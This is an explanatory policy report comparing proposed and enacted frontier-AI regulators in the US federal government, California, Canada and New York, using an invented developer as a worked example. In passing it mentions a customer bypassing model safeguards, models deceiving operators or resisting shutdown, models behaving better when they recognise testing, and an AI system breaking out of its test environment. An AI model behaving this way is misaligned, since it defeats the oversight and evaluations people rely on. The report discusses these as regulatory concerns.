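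**Release and incident.** Larkmoor releases the model to those customers. To offer a chatbot to the public later, it would have to apply again, because that would substantially change the group of users. Four months after the release, a customer gets past the safeguards and uses the model to break into a hospital's network. Larkmoor's reporting plan should now take effect, but that depends largely on how the rules define an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the EU's duty to report serious incidents already depends on one definition of uncertain scope. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. The institute thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. An American agency could avoid this problem by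 listing examples of reportable incidents in a rule before it issued its first permit.

**Suspension.** If officials saw an imminent threat to national security, they could use the draft's emergency powers to suspend Larkmoor's permits, seize the weights, restrict its access to hardware or halt frontier AI work altogether. Accounts differ on how long these powers last. Mowshowitz reads the draft as letting the president declare an emergency for up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it. Neil Chilson, a critic writing in Reason, put the period at six months, and Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Mowshowitz and Green-Lowe could both be right if the agency can act on its own for two months and the president can then extend the emergency to a year. An ordinary security failure at one customer might not qualify as an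 emergency, in which case the agency would have to rely on the permit's conditions.

Ignoring an emergency order or training a model after the agency had refused a permit would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would be only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that this creates a bad incentive, because a company that expects a refusal faces a lighter penalty if it never applies.

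**Appeal.** If the panel had refused the deployment permit, Larkmoor could have gone to the appeals board and then to court. Mowshowitz objected that this gives a company several chances to overturn a correct refusal, although the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model. The draft partly addresses this by giving a second senior official legal standing to challenge an administrator who is not cautious enough. Jules Robins, another reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, pointed out this provision but warned that confidentiality rules could hinder that official.

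### A narrower office in the Commerce Department

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office's evaluations could have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Republican Mitt Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent.

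The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, are available to users in the United States, and are either general-purpose or designed for work in one of the listed fields. Larkmoor's model, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would only just qualify, and the version that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time would not. The Center for AI Policy's draft would cover both. The Senate bill would also make owners report the location of data centres that can perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, the smallest of these could complete Larkmoor's training run in about two weeks.

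Larkmoor would not need permission to train. It would have to follow the office's standards for red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its flaws, and federal cybersecurity standards for protecting the weights. Before release, it would run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results. The office could then start a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. It could prohibit deployment if it found Larkmoor had not done enough to reduce one of the listed risks, but it would have to explain why. Larkmoor could ask for a second review and appeal to the commerce secretary, each with another 90-day limit.

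This is a power to stop a release, not a licence. The bill does not expressly require Larkmoor to wait for a review to finish, although the commerce secretary could set timelines by regulation. It also gives no express power to recall a model after release. But knowingly deploying a prohibited model could bring up to ten years in prison, and other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

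The list of risks matters most if Larkmoor's tests show that the model deceives its operators or tries to avoid shutdown. Under the Center for AI Policy's draft, this behaviour would count against the evidence of alignment. The Senate bill would let the office study the behaviour and report on it to Congress, but the office could not ban the model for that alone. It would have to link the behaviour to one of the five risks, for example by arguing that a deceptive model with hacking skills was a cyber threat.

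The office would have considerable freedom within its five subjects. It would write the evaluation, the scoring rubrics and the regulations within a year of enactment. It would also set the baseline, a measure of how well a person could create each kind of threat without a frontier model, much as Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. But it could not change which models the law covers. The commerce secretary would recommend changes to that definition at least every two years, and only Congress could enact them.

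The bill authorised $50 million, with no provision on whether the sum would recur each year, and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, Green-Lowe welcomed the bill as the first federal one to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI, although it left out much of the center's own plan. The bill lapsed at the end of the Congress, 15 days after Romney introduced it, when he also retired from the Senate.

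### Steps without reliable tests

Several steps in Larkmoor's application would require evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce or check. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analyzes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Khan finds that the necessary evaluation methods do not yet exist, and neither do metrics for loss of control and self-improving AI or certified assessors to apply them.

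The difficulty begins before training. The Center for AI Policy's draft gives credit for a theory of how the model's capabilities will develop, but Anderljung and colleagues found in 2023 that there was "no rigorous method" for telling in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous. Developers can forecast fairly well how much more accurately a larger model will predict text. But the judges would need forecasts of when in training it will learn to find software flaws or design a pathogen, which are much harder to make.

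Evidence that a finished model is "robustly aligned" is harder still to obtain. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised that they were being tested. Larkmoor's model could therefore behave better with evaluators than with customers. For weapons and hacking, testers can at least compare what people achieve with and without the model. This makes the Senate bill's shorter list easier to enforce, but the list leaves out the risk that is hardest to measure.

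For its extremely high-concern tier, the draft requires the agency to consider whether a developer has mathematical proof that its system is robustly aligned, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or to replicate on its own. Mowshowitz expected that no system that belonged in the tier would meet these tests with 2024 methods. The deadlines could also cause a problem, because if the agency took all the time allowed, it would define the tier 18 months before it said how a system in the tier could qualify for release.

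The Center for AI Policy's next draft, *Model Legislation* (30 April 2025), instead bases permits on independent private audits. The agency would then have to hire fewer people, but the audits would need the certified assessors whom Khan found to be missing. The agency could not certify assessors for loss of control without an accepted test to examine them on. An agency that opened in 2027 could use established methods to check Larkmoor's defences against theft, its customer identity checks and its insurance. The agency's judges would have to rely on expert opinion about whether the model would stay under human control, and a refusal on that ground would be the easiest kind for Larkmoor to challenge in court.

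## What happened when California, Canada and New York tried to set up a regulator?

The licensing proposals in Washington never came to a vote. Bills in California, Canada and New York got further, but only New York now has an office with power to write rules for frontier developers. That office can make developers disclose more, but it cannot change which companies the law covers or stop a model's release. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have created a board to approve rules, but the governor vetoed it. Canada's bill died in Parliament in January 2025.

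### California's board

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm" from the largest models, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. An early version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, the division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the attorney general on possible violations, and issued guidance and standards.

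Legislators first strengthened the proposed division and then dropped it. Amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* placed it under a new Board of Frontier Models and let it update the definition of a covered model from 2027. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that the division would also make rules to prevent unreasonable risks and advise the governor on AI incidents that might justify a state of emergency. The same month, Anthropic asked the legislature to drop the division and rely more on penalties for actual harm. In August, legislators removed the division from the bill, expanded the board from five members to nine, and gave the rulemaking to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state department.

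The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed required the agency to update the compute thresholds, set binding requirements for the independent audits that developers had to commission, and issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The agency had to do all three by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The board had to approve anything the agency wrote before it took effect. Developers had to consider the guidance but did not have to follow it.

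The agency's power over thresholds would have let it narrow the law's coverage of models trained from scratch but hardly widen it. Until 2027 the bill covered such a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The agency could later change the number of operations, but it could adjust the dollar figure only for inflation. If it had decided that models trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations were dangerous and lowered the threshold to match, those models would still have fallen outside the law. Each would cost about $20 million to train at the price the original figures imply, which is about $1 for every 10¹⁸ operations. If that price then halved, $100 million would buy 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the cost test alone would exempt every model below that level. The agency had more room to widen coverage of fine-tuned models, for which the cost test was $10 million.

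The board would also have been less independent than its rules of conduct suggest. The bill barred members from taking instructions from anyone, yet whoever appointed a member could dismiss that member at any time. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. One of the five had to come from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. That would have ruled out most people at the leading developers, who usually hold shares in their employer.

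Neither the board nor the agency could fine a developer, license a model or stop a release. The bill itself prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so this duty, the most important in the bill, would have applied even if the agency had never issued a regulation. The attorney general would enforce the bill and could ask a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

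Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Anthropic concluded after the August changes that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the board's powers in his veto message. He also wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". That requirement is usually an argument for delegated rulemaking, but this board could not have met it, because the bill fixed the cost test and the board would have been unable to regulate cheap models.

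### Advice instead of rules

Newsom then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to study frontier AI policy. Their June 2025 report urged policymakers to provide a way to update the thresholds and to replace compute with another measure. Wiener drew on the report for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

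SB 53 does not set up a regulator. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

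An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the removal of this power among changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Those changes also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted amendments. They argued that coverage should depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. Anthropic supported the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

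The AGORA database's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which gives the Department of Technology only an advisory role. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend to the legislature whether and how to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It should favour definitions that a developer can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, which developers may then follow instead. It cannot use this power to create a duty of its own.

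The department can recommend a wider range of changes than the vetoed board could have made by rule, such as a capability test or a lower revenue threshold. But every change needs a new Act. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, and most California statutes take effect on the following 1 January. On that timetable, a change recommended at the start of 2027 would bind developers in 2028.

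### Canada's unfinished definition

Canada's government left many more decisions to regulations. It introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The Act covered commercial AI in general and did not single out frontier models.

A company responsible for a "high-impact system" would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor its safeguards, publish a plain description of the system and tell the minister about material harm. The bill left the criteria for a high-impact system to regulations that the federal cabinet would write, so a member of Parliament who voted for the bill could not have known whether it covered hiring software, chatbots or both. Regulations would also set out how companies should assess risks and what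 measures they should take.

The enforcement powers were much more definite. The minister of innovation could order an audit or order a company to stop using a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for breaking the main duties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater, and the worst offences carried up to C$25 million or 5%. The minister could also appoint a senior ministry official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, with delegated enforcement powers. The commissioner would have had no protection from the minister's direction and no power to make regulations.

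Critics including Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected to the number of decisions left to regulations and to the commissioner's lack of independence. The ministry that would enforce the Act was also responsible for promoting Canada's AI industry. In March 2023 the ministry published a companion paper that defended the design as flexible and promised wide consultation. It expected the regulations to take about two years after the bill passed, so the Act would not come into force before 2025. Consultation would not have resolved the main objection, which was that Parliament had to approve the powers before it saw how the government meant to use them.

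In October and November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent amendments to the House of Commons committee studying the bill. They wrote seven classes of high-impact system into the Act:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, and on what terms
- biometric identification and analysis
- the moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
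- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing

Cabinet could still change the list. The amendments also added duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which would have brought frontier models clearly within the Act. They described the commissioner's role more fully but kept the post inside the ministry.

The list largely dealt with the complaint that nobody could tell what the Act covered, but it also gave opponents something specific to attack. Technology companies told the committee that ranking online content did not belong on the same list as policing or health care. Civil society groups wanted the government to take the AI part out of Bill C-27 and start again with proper consultation. The committee began its detailed votes in 2024 with the privacy part of the bill and never reached the AI part. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who had announced that he would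 resign, had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and every government bill still before it, including C-27.

The next government did not revive the Act. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the following month that the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Canada has had an AI safety institute since November 2024, but it does research and cannot compel developers to do anything.

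### New York's office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version prohibited deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Developers would have had to send their safety protocols to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The bill did not create a new office or assign anyone to keep its definitions up to date.

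Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The rewrite, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and created an office with the power to write rules in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. It also removed the prohibition on risky releases, the strongest duty the new office might have enforced.

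Section 1429 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the office its powers. The office can adopt regulations to implement the Act "as needed". It "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. The examples given are providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office. A developer could argue that "may consider" lets the office consider such requirements but not impose them. A court would probably reject that argument, because the sentence would then add nothing to the office's powers.

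The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad, which is fair where information is concerned. Without new legislation, the office could require every large developer to submit a detailed account of each incident and what the developer did afterwards. But all the examples in section 1429 concern information, and nothing in the Act lets the office set a safety test that a model must pass or change the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It can only recommend such amendments in an annual report, the first of which covers the period up to 2028.

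In September 2026, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 would itself have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down. The New York office could probably make developers disclose whether they have such a switch. Ordering them to build one would go beyond reporting and publication, and a new Act would give the state a much firmer legal basis for doing so.

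The Act also creates a register of large developers. A developer with revenue above $500 million may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's main owners and contacts, and must be renewed every two years. This resembles a licence, but the office has no stated ground for refusing a statement, however dangerous the model. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of any covered company's annual revenue. The attorney general might also seek the Act's larger penalties by arguing that the statement is a document the Act requires developers to transmit.

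The funding is more generous than anything in the federal bills. Large developers must cover all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act, in proportional shares, so the office does not depend on an annual vote for its budget. The Act does not specify whether the shares should be based on revenue, computing power or something else. Because so few companies share the costs, that choice could significantly affect how much each one pays.

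The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a federal law preempts it first. Hochul did not announce the office's first full-time hire until 21 September 2026. By mid-November the office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, had opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office's first practical task will be to run the incident-reporting system. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

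### Which powers survived

The table compares the final form of each measure, with Canada's bill as the government proposed to amend it in 2023.

| Measure | Who could change what the law covers | What else officials could decide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A state agency, with the board's approval, for compute thresholds only | Audit rules; non-binding guidance | Vetoed, September 2024 |
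| SB 53 | The legislature, on a department's advice | Which federal reporting rules count as equivalent | In force since January 2026 |
| Canada's AI Act | Cabinet, starting from seven listed classes | How companies assess and reduce risk; orders to stop using a system | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| RAISE Act | The legislature, on the office's advice | Extra reporting and publication; each developer's share of the costs | Takes effect January 2027 |

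In both measures that became law, officials can collect information, but legislators decide which companies have to provide it. Wiener's second bill lost the attorney general's power over which companies it covered, and Canada's government wrote its definition into the bill, instead of leaving it to future regulations, after critics attacked it. It seems harder to delegate decisions about which companies are regulated than about what they must report.

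The evidence for even that modest conclusion is mixed. California's legislature voted in 2024 to let an agency change the thresholds, and Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons. Canada's members of Parliament never voted on the amended definition, and the bill died when the prime minister resigned. The clearest case of legislators removing such a power is SB 53, but they removed it together with the audits and most of the penalty, which opponents may have cared about far more.

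The three cases are also hard to treat as separate tests. New York copied much of California's text, many of the same companies lobbied in both states, and Canada was also trying to regulate hiring software and police systems. None of the measures included a power to license frontier models, so their fate is weak evidence of whether a licensing bill could pass. New York's office has also not yet used its power. If it requests a lot of information in 2027 and developers comply, legislators elsewhere may find section 1429 easy to copy. A successful lawsuit over the words "may consider" would leave the office with little more to do than keep a register and receive incident reports.

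## What would the federal plans of 2026 create?

Most of the federal plans of 2026 would place oversight of frontier AI inside an existing department, usually Commerce, under officials who answer to the president. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which three House Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July. It would let a new under secretary set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. It would also override much of what California and New York have enacted. Congress had passed none of the plans by early December. Every pending bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers convenes.

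### What the June order set up

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, and neither did a draft from May. Before he signed it, some of his officials had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. That comparison suggested that models would need approval before release.

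The order sets up a procedure but no new agency. Under the Federal Register text, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. The 30 days come before this limited release, so if a developer used all 30 and then gave its partners access a month before the public launch, the government would first get access about two months before the launch.

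The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work. NIST, which houses the testing center CAISI, has only a consulting role. These agencies fit the order's subject, which is hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the NSA's benchmark. The Congressional Research Service says that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the review may be too short to identify a model's risks.

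### The two June bills

In the same week as the order, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill to put CAISI into law, released a much larger discussion draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their Great American AI Act would have required the largest developers to undergo outside checks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director. The center would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its reported funding, and could pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

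CAISI's own guidelines would be voluntary, but every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The draft calls these auditors independent verification organisations. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Without the second check, a developer could pass by following a weak framework. The summary mentions no power for CAISI to stop a release, although federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction.

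One safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covered much besides safety, including scholarships, layoff notices and a study of liquid cooling for data centers.

Obernolte's narrower bill reached a committee vote later that month. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. It would authorise a fifth of the larger draft's annual budget, and developers could still decline to submit their models.

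### The FRONTIER Act's rules and audits

Obernolte and Trahan then rewrote the frontier part of their draft and introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July. That week an OpenAI system had broken out of its testing environment, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

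The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, commission an independent audit every year and register with the Commerce Department.
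- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years. It must also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts about five companies in the top tier. It welcomes the spending test because the June draft used only revenue, which would have let a well-funded laboratory with no products avoid the duties of a large developer. The new test only partly solves this, since a company has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would still not need a safety framework or an audit.

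A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make the rules through notice-and-comment. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, establish a licensing system for verification organisations, and define which changes to a model are big enough to need a new report. The framework rules must cover a list of subjects "at a minimum", so the under secretary could add others. Because large developers must comply with their frameworks, the under secretary could regulate a company's conduct through rules about what its framework must contain. This makes the authority wider than the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) suggests in calling it narrow. New York's office, by contrast, can add only reporting and publication duties.

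The under secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds that determine coverage, but could never lower them. If a developer learned to match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations using a quarter of the compute, the new model would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the Act, however dangerous it was, until Congress amended the threshold. Under the bill, the under secretary must set thresholds that cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, but could not always do so without the power to lower them.

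The verification organisations would report simultaneously to the government and the developer at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the auditor would then have a week to judge whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would have to send the under secretary its own report, with a summary of the main findings that includes the auditor's opinion. A developer would break the law if it failed to respond or made a material misrepresentation in that report, but the bill does not expressly require it to accept a recommendation. The under secretary's rules might fill this gap, because they must include circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". But only auditors hold licences under the bill, so a developer could argue that the clause applies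 only to auditors.

The auditors would judge a company against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model that escapes control. The bill mentions probability and magnitude but gives no formula. On a simple expected-value reading, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster costs:

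0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

A model expected to bring $10 billion of benefits would then pass the test easily, failing only if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 100. Nobody can yet estimate that chance to within a factor of ten. The test also sets no separate limit on the risk to people who gain nothing from the model.

### The power to suspend a model

The bill would give its strongest power to the commerce secretary rather than the under secretary. The secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could overrule any objection.

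Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on Larkmoor, the invented developer, on 1 March. Larkmoor could ask for a hearing by 11 March, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April at the latest. Before then, the secretary could replace it with a final order, which would last 90 days, until about mid-July. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

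Until the final order, Larkmoor could bring only constitutional claims in court. After that order, it could ask the federal district court in Washington to set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. That would be a serious harm if the secretary is wrong, though Larkmoor would see the information behind the order, and the secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

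The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a distant disaster. A secretary could therefore argue that any model with a material chance of causing a catastrophe already poses an imminent risk, although a court might insist on the word's ordinary meaning.

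An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would do little about open weights that others had already downloaded.

The same part of the bill would limit the kind of improvised control that took Anthropic's models offline in June. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and notify Congress within three days of issuing any order. A future secretary might avoid these requirements by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign users. A developer in Anthropic's position would then have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial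 part of the real reason.

The under secretary's office is the weakest part of the design. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that most of the Act depends on this office, yet only one line in the definitions creates it. That line lets the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote. The bill authorises no general budget and omits the special hiring powers in the June draft. Its fees from developers would cover only the cost of running the register. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for the whole industry and license auditors for companies that spend billions, with no guaranteed staff.

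### Other plans, from July to November

In the week that Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, other House members proposed a "kill switch" bill. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both, because the FRONTIER Act would block any other emergency power over catastrophic risk unless that power expressly referred to the Act.

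The American AI Security Act followed in September. In October, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation and executive action. They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Mandatory standards would go beyond the July bill, which lets each company write its own framework above a federal minimum.

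*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from November, borrows instead from nuclear safety and bank supervision. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree within six months on a common scale of AI hazards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle pathogens.

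Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They could check safeguards during training, before a company used a model internally, whereas an auditor who reports every six months might miss a whole training run. However, the framework has no stated procedure for disagreements and gives examiners no express power to stop a training run over the company's objection.

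On 19 November, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that would put an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, giving the regulator more institutional structure than a one-line definition would. The same day, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act.

The table compares the June order with three of the plans for legislation. The FRONTIER Act's row describes the July bill.

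| Plan | Where the body sits | Who leads it | Binding rules | Corrections and stop orders | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No new body; several agencies share the work | No single leader | None for developers | None under the order | Not addressed |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI, in Commerce | A director whom the commerce secretary appoints | CAISI licenses auditors; its guidelines are voluntary | No such power in the sponsor's summary | Displaces laws aimed at model development for three years |
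| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | An under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints | Yes, on safety frameworks, auditors and model changes | Auditors recommend corrections; the secretary can suspend a model | Displaces laws on three subjects, with no end date |
| November framework | Several agencies set standards; examiners work inside companies | Not stated | Required safeguards, but no stated rulemaking procedure | Not stated | Not addressed |

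### What would happen to state laws?

When a federal law preempts a state law, the state can no longer enforce it. Congress had fought over AI preemption before any of these plans appeared. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself.

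The June draft would have preempted for three years all state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Besides the frontier safety laws, these included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another California law on watermarks, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

The FRONTIER Act would restrict states less broadly, but its restrictions would last until Congress repealed them. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office says the clause targets statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. New York's new office would lose most of its work. States could still enforce general laws, protect children from AI and regulate how businesses use it.

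On a plain reading, the bill would also let states impose some rules stricter than those it blocks. A state could not license frontier models, because the clause covers any approval a developer must obtain before release. The clause also covers disclosures, audits and incident reports, but not a duty to build a kill switch, which Governor Hochul has suggested, or a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in California's vetoed bill. Developers would probably argue that the federal scheme implicitly bars these measures too, and the courts would have to decide.

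The word "new" could also cause problems. If it means obligations that a state adds after the Act passes, SB 53 would survive, contrary to the sponsor's aim. If it does not, California could lose its reporting rule months before a federal one was working. Preemption would begin on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the incident-reporting system might not exist for 180 days.

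Supporters of preemption stress the cost of complying with many different state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must override state laws because a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, also wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

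Opponents want Congress to set minimum standards that states can exceed. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws.

The argument for one national system is strongest for incident reports, where filing similar forms in several states on different deadlines adds little safety. It is weaker for the timetable in the FRONTIER Act, because Congress could get the same uniformity by letting state laws continue until the under secretary's rules took effect. Congress could also set a national standard without forbidding state laws on subjects that the federal regulator does not regulate.

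### Could Congress make the regulator independent?

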